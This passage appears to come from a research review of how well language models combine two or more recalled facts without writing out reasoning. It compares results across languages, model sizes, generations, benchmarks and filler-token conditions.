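In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested two larger open models in five languages, with questions such as "What is the capital of Rod Laver's nationality?" They kept the head entity's name in English throughout. They included a question only if the model could answer both one-hop questions in the language concerned and failed two shortened versions of the two-hop question in all five languages. This removes guessable questions whether or not the model answers the full question correctly. The rates below are calculated from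 their counts.

| Language | Llama 3.1 70B: correct / known | Rate | Qwen 2.5 72B: correct / known | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,538 / 10,059 | 35% | 1,700 / 4,101 | 41% |
| Korean | 2,467 / 7,106 | 35% | 1,977 / 7,395 | 27% |
| Chinese | 1,981 / 6,672 | 30% | 795 / 2,654 | 30% |
| Japanese | 2,290 / 6,982 | 33% | 1,952 / 5,994 | 33% |
| Spanish | 2,653 / 7,967 | 33% | 2,242 / 8,960 | 25% |

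Latent two-hop success clearly occurs in languages other than English. Llama's and Qwen's rates are about four times the overall rates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on SOCRATES, but this doesn't mean they are better at combining facts, because the questions follow the design of Biran and colleagues, with a much wider range of bridges, and the shortened versions don't detect every association between a head entity and its answer. The totals also combine all bridge types, so they can't show whether the gap between countries and years exists in other languages.

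Differences between the languages are hard to interpret for the same reason. Qwen's rate is much higher in English than in Spanish, but in Spanish more than twice as many questions met the conditions, and it answered 542 more correctly. As with models that know different facts, a fair comparison would use only the questions that met the conditions in both languages.

Kim and colleagues examined individual questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, even though it knew both facts in that language. They strengthened the output of the attention components they believed carried the bridge entity to the answer. This corrected up to 51.7% of these failures without further training, so at least some failures occur after the model has found the bridge. Repeating the intervention on year questions, with an equal number of randomly chosen components as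 a control, would help show whether models also find the year but fail to use it.

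## How the rate changes with model size and model generation

Whether larger models combine facts better is a separate question from whether newer models do. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, trained with much the same text and methods, so a comparison within a family mainly shows the effect of size. A new generation also brings new training text and methods. Companies seldom publish the sizes of closed models, so a gain between generations of these models could still be an effect of size.

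Within a model family, the measured gains from size are mostly modest. Some newer models do far better than GPT-4, but the evidence for a large jump comes from one set of questions and depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Larger models of the same family

Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap, measured it in GPT-3 models of different sizes. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, larger models improved faster on one-hop questions than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink. Two-hop accuracy can still rise a lot while the gap stays the same. Suppose a small model recalls both facts for 200 of 1,000 questions and combines them for 100, while a larger model recalls both for 600 and combines them for 300. Accuracy triples from 10% to 30%, but the gap is 50% in both models because each fails to combine half the pairs it recalls.

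Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap does shrink with size. In the Llama 3 family it fell from 72% at 1 billion weights to 39% at 405 billion, and in OLMo 2 from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size brought a smaller improvement. These figures combine four tasks with 100 examples each, from a collection that includes translation and arithmetic as well as facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick note that their method differs from that of Press and colleagues. Lucky guesses also count as successes when the gap is calculated, so part of the decline could come from better guessing.

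Yang and colleagues' tests on the hidden states of Llama 2 suggest that model size helps one hop more than the other. The first-hop test measures how often the real description raises recall of the bridge entity. The second-hop test measures how often strengthening that recall brings the two-hop answer closer to the one-hop answer. The table gives each rate at the best layer and, in brackets, how many of the 52 question types exceeded 80%.

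| Test | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with a different head entity | 71% (18) | 72% (25) | 78% (34) |
| First hop, compared with a different relation | 63% (21) | 64% (27) | 76% (38) |
| Second hop | 64% (10) | 65% (7) | 61% (5) |

The increase in the second row is larger after correction for chance successes, with the share of prompts that show a real effect rising from 26% to 52%. For the second hop, the corrected share falls from 28% to 22%.

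With more than 45,000 prompts, sampling error can't explain that fall, but the method might. The second-hop test changes one token in one layer. The largest model has 80 layers instead of 32, so it may spread the same work over more layers, and changing one layer would then have less effect. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the flat second hop could explain why Press and colleagues saw no improvement with size.

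The share of prompts that passed both tests rose from 38% to 43% with the changed relation, and did not rise with the changed head entity. A better first hop would by itself produce an increase about as large as the one with the changed relation, so that increase may not reflect progress in linking the hops. If the two tests were independent, the expected joint rate would rise from 40% to 0.76 × 0.61 = 46%.

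SOCRATES measures the answers themselves, with likely shortcuts removed. In four model families, larger models combined facts slightly better than smaller ones. For example, GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points on questions whose facts both models knew. The gap is small in percentage points but may be large relative to the smaller model's rate, since GPT-4o's overall rate is only 7.6%.

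Among the smallest models, adding weights may not improve two-hop accuracy. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million weights on entities that had never appeared in composite facts during training. At all three sizes, the models correctly answered 93% to 94% of the one-hop questions and 1% of the two-hop questions.

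Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't make small models succeed either. In the birth-year test of *Physics of Language Models*, only transformers with 8 billion weights beat guessing. Results from October 2026 show that much larger open models do combine facts from the prompt, so size may matter for this skill. But those models also differ in their training, and no published series follows a single model family across the whole range of sizes.

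### Writing out the intermediate step

When GPT-4o could write a chain of thought, it correctly answered 92.8% of the SOCRATES questions whose facts it knew, compared with 7.6% when it had to answer immediately. The rate with a chain of thought also grew much faster with model size, so the gap is wider in larger models.

If both rates cover the same questions, writing recovered at least

(92.8 − 7.6) / (100 − 7.6) = 92%

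of the latent failures. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a smaller recovery of 70% to 75% on its own questions. It counted a failure only when the model had passed two checks, one on the single facts and one on sub-questions matched to the full question. It attributes much of the failure to what happens while the model produces its answer, since the knowledge is there when the model reasons in writing.

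Written reasoning helped by only ten points in one comparison by Khandelwal and Pavlick, compared with 85 points on SOCRATES. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning, had a compositionality gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning. The difference may be smaller partly because DeepSeek-V3 already composed 59% of these examples, which left less to gain.

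### Newer models on number questions

Greenblatt's tests, which mostly join facts through numbers, give the clearest sign of progress between generations. The newest models he tested date from late 2025. The filler in the table is the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. For GPT-4, the table gives the best result from three conditions: filler, five repeats of the question, and neither.

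| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not reported | 9.7% (best condition) | Not reported | 3.9% (best condition) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%, so GPT-4 did little better than that on two-hop questions and no better on three-hop questions. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The questions were answerable, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of them right when it could reason in writing, and over 95% at every number of hops.

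The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users can't turn its reasoning off. To get answers without reasoning, Greenblatt started the model's replies for it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and counted a reply as wrong if it came back with reasoning. The model might still have reasoned sometimes without OpenRouter returning the text. He puts the chance that something like this greatly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. As evidence against this, he points out that Gemini still failed at four hops, which hidden reasoning should have made easy. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, and raising the limit hardly changed the results. The unusual set-up could also have lowered Gemini's score.

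Without Gemini, the differences between models are much smaller. Opus 4 did about three times as well as GPT-4, but the newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. A company's newer model is not always better at this, even when it is better at most other things. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so it is impossible to tell whether Opus 4.5 did worse because it has fewer layers or because its training changed something else.

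The near-chance result at four hops also says something about the limits of the progress. If every added hop succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would score

three hops: 0.6² = 36%
four hops: 0.6³ = 22%.

The three-hop result of 34% is close to this, but the four-hop result is far lower. Running out of layers would cause such a drop, though the four-hop questions also use a different mix of facts.

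In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he set two test questions on the prediction site Manifold. The easier one asks for the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro this question 128 times each, and both were right every time. The harder one asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini named lead in 80% of attempts with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did.

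Both questions had been public for years, so they could have been in the models' training data, perhaps with the answers. Greenblatt's larger sets of similar questions avoid most of this risk. In the earlier comparison of sums and elements, Gemini 3 Pro answered 36% of the harder kind correctly, so its 80% on Gao's question was partly due to luck or to the question being easy.

### Two test sets that don't form one curve

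GPT-4o's 7.6% on SOCRATES and Gemini's 60% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show an eightfold improvement in a year or two.

Greenblatt reports raw accuracy, where a question counts as wrong even if the model never knew one of the facts. Latent composability leaves such questions out. For Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions, this makes almost no difference. It could make a large one for an older model. If GPT-4 knew both facts for only half the questions, its 9.7% would become

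9.7 / 50 = 19.4%

of the pairs it knew. Raw accuracy also includes lucky guesses, which the SOCRATES scoring tries to remove.

The questions also differ. In Greenblatt's two-hop questions, the bridge is typically a number, to which the model often has to add 1900, but in some it is an award winner or a US state. The bridge is a year in more than 96% of SOCRATES questions, and the rest include questions with a country as the bridge, on which GPT-4o already did very well. SOCRATES excludes any question whose head entity and answer appear in the same document, while Greenblatt relied on facts from unrelated subjects. His headline figures were also measured with 300 filler tokens, which Yang and colleagues did not use.

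Nobody appears to have published a rerun of SOCRATES on later models. A rerun would settle much of this with little effort, particularly if it included GPT-4o again, because comparing the models on shared questions would show how much of the change comes from combining facts and how much from knowing more of them.

### Open models tested in 2026

The closest substitute is *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. It used chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, 200 for each length, built from 30 relations such as director, founder and birth year. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" It tested each model only on chains for which the model had answered every one-hop question correctly, so its rate has the same kind of denominator as latent composability.

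Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, combined 37% to 64% of the two-hop chains from memory. None exceeded 12% on chains of four or more hops. If each added hop succeeded 64% of the time, the rate at four hops would be 26%, so even the best model's rate fell faster than that, as Gemini's did in Greenblatt's tests.

These rates are well above the 7.6% for GPT-4o on SOCRATES, but the filters behind them are weaker. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly links two of its non-consecutive entities, or if an entity's name appears inside the name of an earlier one. They did not search documents. An article about Steven Spielberg will probably mention both *Jaws* and 1946, his year of birth, so the SOCRATES rule would reject their example. They also do not describe a test with shortened questions. The bridge in their example is a person and the answer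 is a year, whereas in SOCRATES the year is usually the bridge.

Shi gives another reason not to treat a high rate as progress. With their original facts and no chain of thought, three models of 7 to 8 billion weights answered 51% to 54% of the 213 two-hop questions. This is about seven times GPT-4o's rate, but it doesn't show that the small models combine facts seven times as well. Shi describes no filter against shortcuts for these questions.

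Comparing models on the same test is safer than comparing them across tests. Two of Shi's models are almost the same size but come from successive generations of Qwen. Qwen 2.5 got 54% right and Qwen 3 got 52%, so the change of generation made no visible difference on that test. Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2 and the later, reasoning-trained K2.5 on sums of two recalled facts. Without filler, K2 got 27% right and K2.5 got 39%. This is a real improvement, but the two facts in a sum can be recalled independently, while in a two-hop question the second fact depends on the first.

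Detkov and colleagues also tested combining facts separately from recalling them. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains, all three large models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. So they can follow a chain immediately when the prompt states each link. Their difficulty with two-hop questions is in using an unnamed entity to retrieve a fact from their weights.

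Even when the prompt contains all the facts, success depends on the form of the problem. In a second test, the prompt contained a random network of 50 to 60 labelled points and a list of the connections between them. The three models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The other 12 models, which range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, also did much worse at two steps. This task is harder than following a chain, because each point has several neighbours and the model must exclude points that are also one step away. Still, the drop occurred in every model across a 3,500-fold range in size, which suggests that adding weights alone doesn't remove the weakness.

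### What the newer models might be doing better

The higher scores on Greenblatt's questions could simply reflect better knowledge. If Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro knew essentially all the facts, as Opus 4.5 did, GPT-4 would combine its known pairs as well as they do only if it knew both facts for

Matching Opus 4 would require 31% of the questions (9.7 / 31), and matching Gemini 3 Pro would require 16% (9.7 / 60).

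That seems far too little for a model that presumably knew the periodic table and most of the famous prize winners. But a direct question is an easy test of recall. A newer model may recall the same facts more strongly or in earlier layers, which would help it with the second hop without raising its one-hop accuracy. Greenblatt's guess that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners is an explanation of this kind.

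Another possibility is that newer models make better use of extra token positions. Filler nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop accuracy and Gemini's three-hop accuracy. But this can't explain Gemini's lead over Opus 4 on two hops, which is 29 points both with filler (60 − 31) and without it (46 − 17). It also doesn't account for the whole improvement since GPT-4, because Opus 4 without filler beats GPT-4 in its best condition.

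Filler also helps some models more than others of similar scale. In Brauer and colleagues' test on the letters of a recalled name, filler raised Kimi K2's score from 69% to 75% and that of a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion weights from 43% to 47%. The Qwen model gained nothing from filler on addition.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the best kind of filler varied between models and tasks. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no solved examples raised it most when the prompt had ten. The researchers also blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. The model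 still did better with filler on multiplication without examples, so some of the gain must come from something other than extra computation on the problem, perhaps from a change in how the model distributes its attention.

None of those tasks requires recalling facts, and the case for extra computation is stronger for tasks that do. When Brauer and colleagues swapped the information stored at filler positions, the answers shifted towards those of another question. *Layer-Order Inversion* also reports that recall builds up from token to token as well as from layer to layer, so recalling a fact at one position makes related facts easier to recall at the next. It leaves open how much this affects the final answer, but reports that the influence is greater in weaker models and on questions with more hops. If so, extra positions may partly compensate for a weakness that is smaller in stronger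 models.

Newer models may also have been trained on more composite facts. They are unlikely to have memorized the answers to Greenblatt's questions, since he kept his dataset out of public view and hardly any ordinary text names the laureate of the year given by 1900 plus an element's atomic number. More plausibly, the composite facts gave them practice at combining facts. In one training condition of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the pretraining text contained composite facts about some of the entities. The model then answered 71% of two-hop test questions about those entities and 1% about the others. It also recalled far fewer single facts about the others (40% against 96%), but that can't explain a drop to 1%, and in other conditions it recalled the single facts and still failed the two-hop questions.

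This experiment suggests that practice helps only with the entities a model practiced on. Training on more text or more synthetic questions would give a model practice with many more entities, which would raise its two-hop accuracy without giving it a new general ability. Users might not notice the difference as long as they ask about entities familiar to the model.

The remaining explanation is a real improvement in carrying an intermediate result forward. Brauer and colleagues' readouts show that such an improvement is possible. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong despite filler, both facts were still readable at the filler positions but their sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to combine them. Gemini's lead without filler is consistent with failing in this way less often, but faster recall or more practice could produce an equally good score, and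 nobody outside Google can examine its hidden states. Researchers could instead run the same readouts and bridge replacements on successive versions of an open family such as Kimi, using only questions whose facts every version knows, to see which of the two hops has improved.
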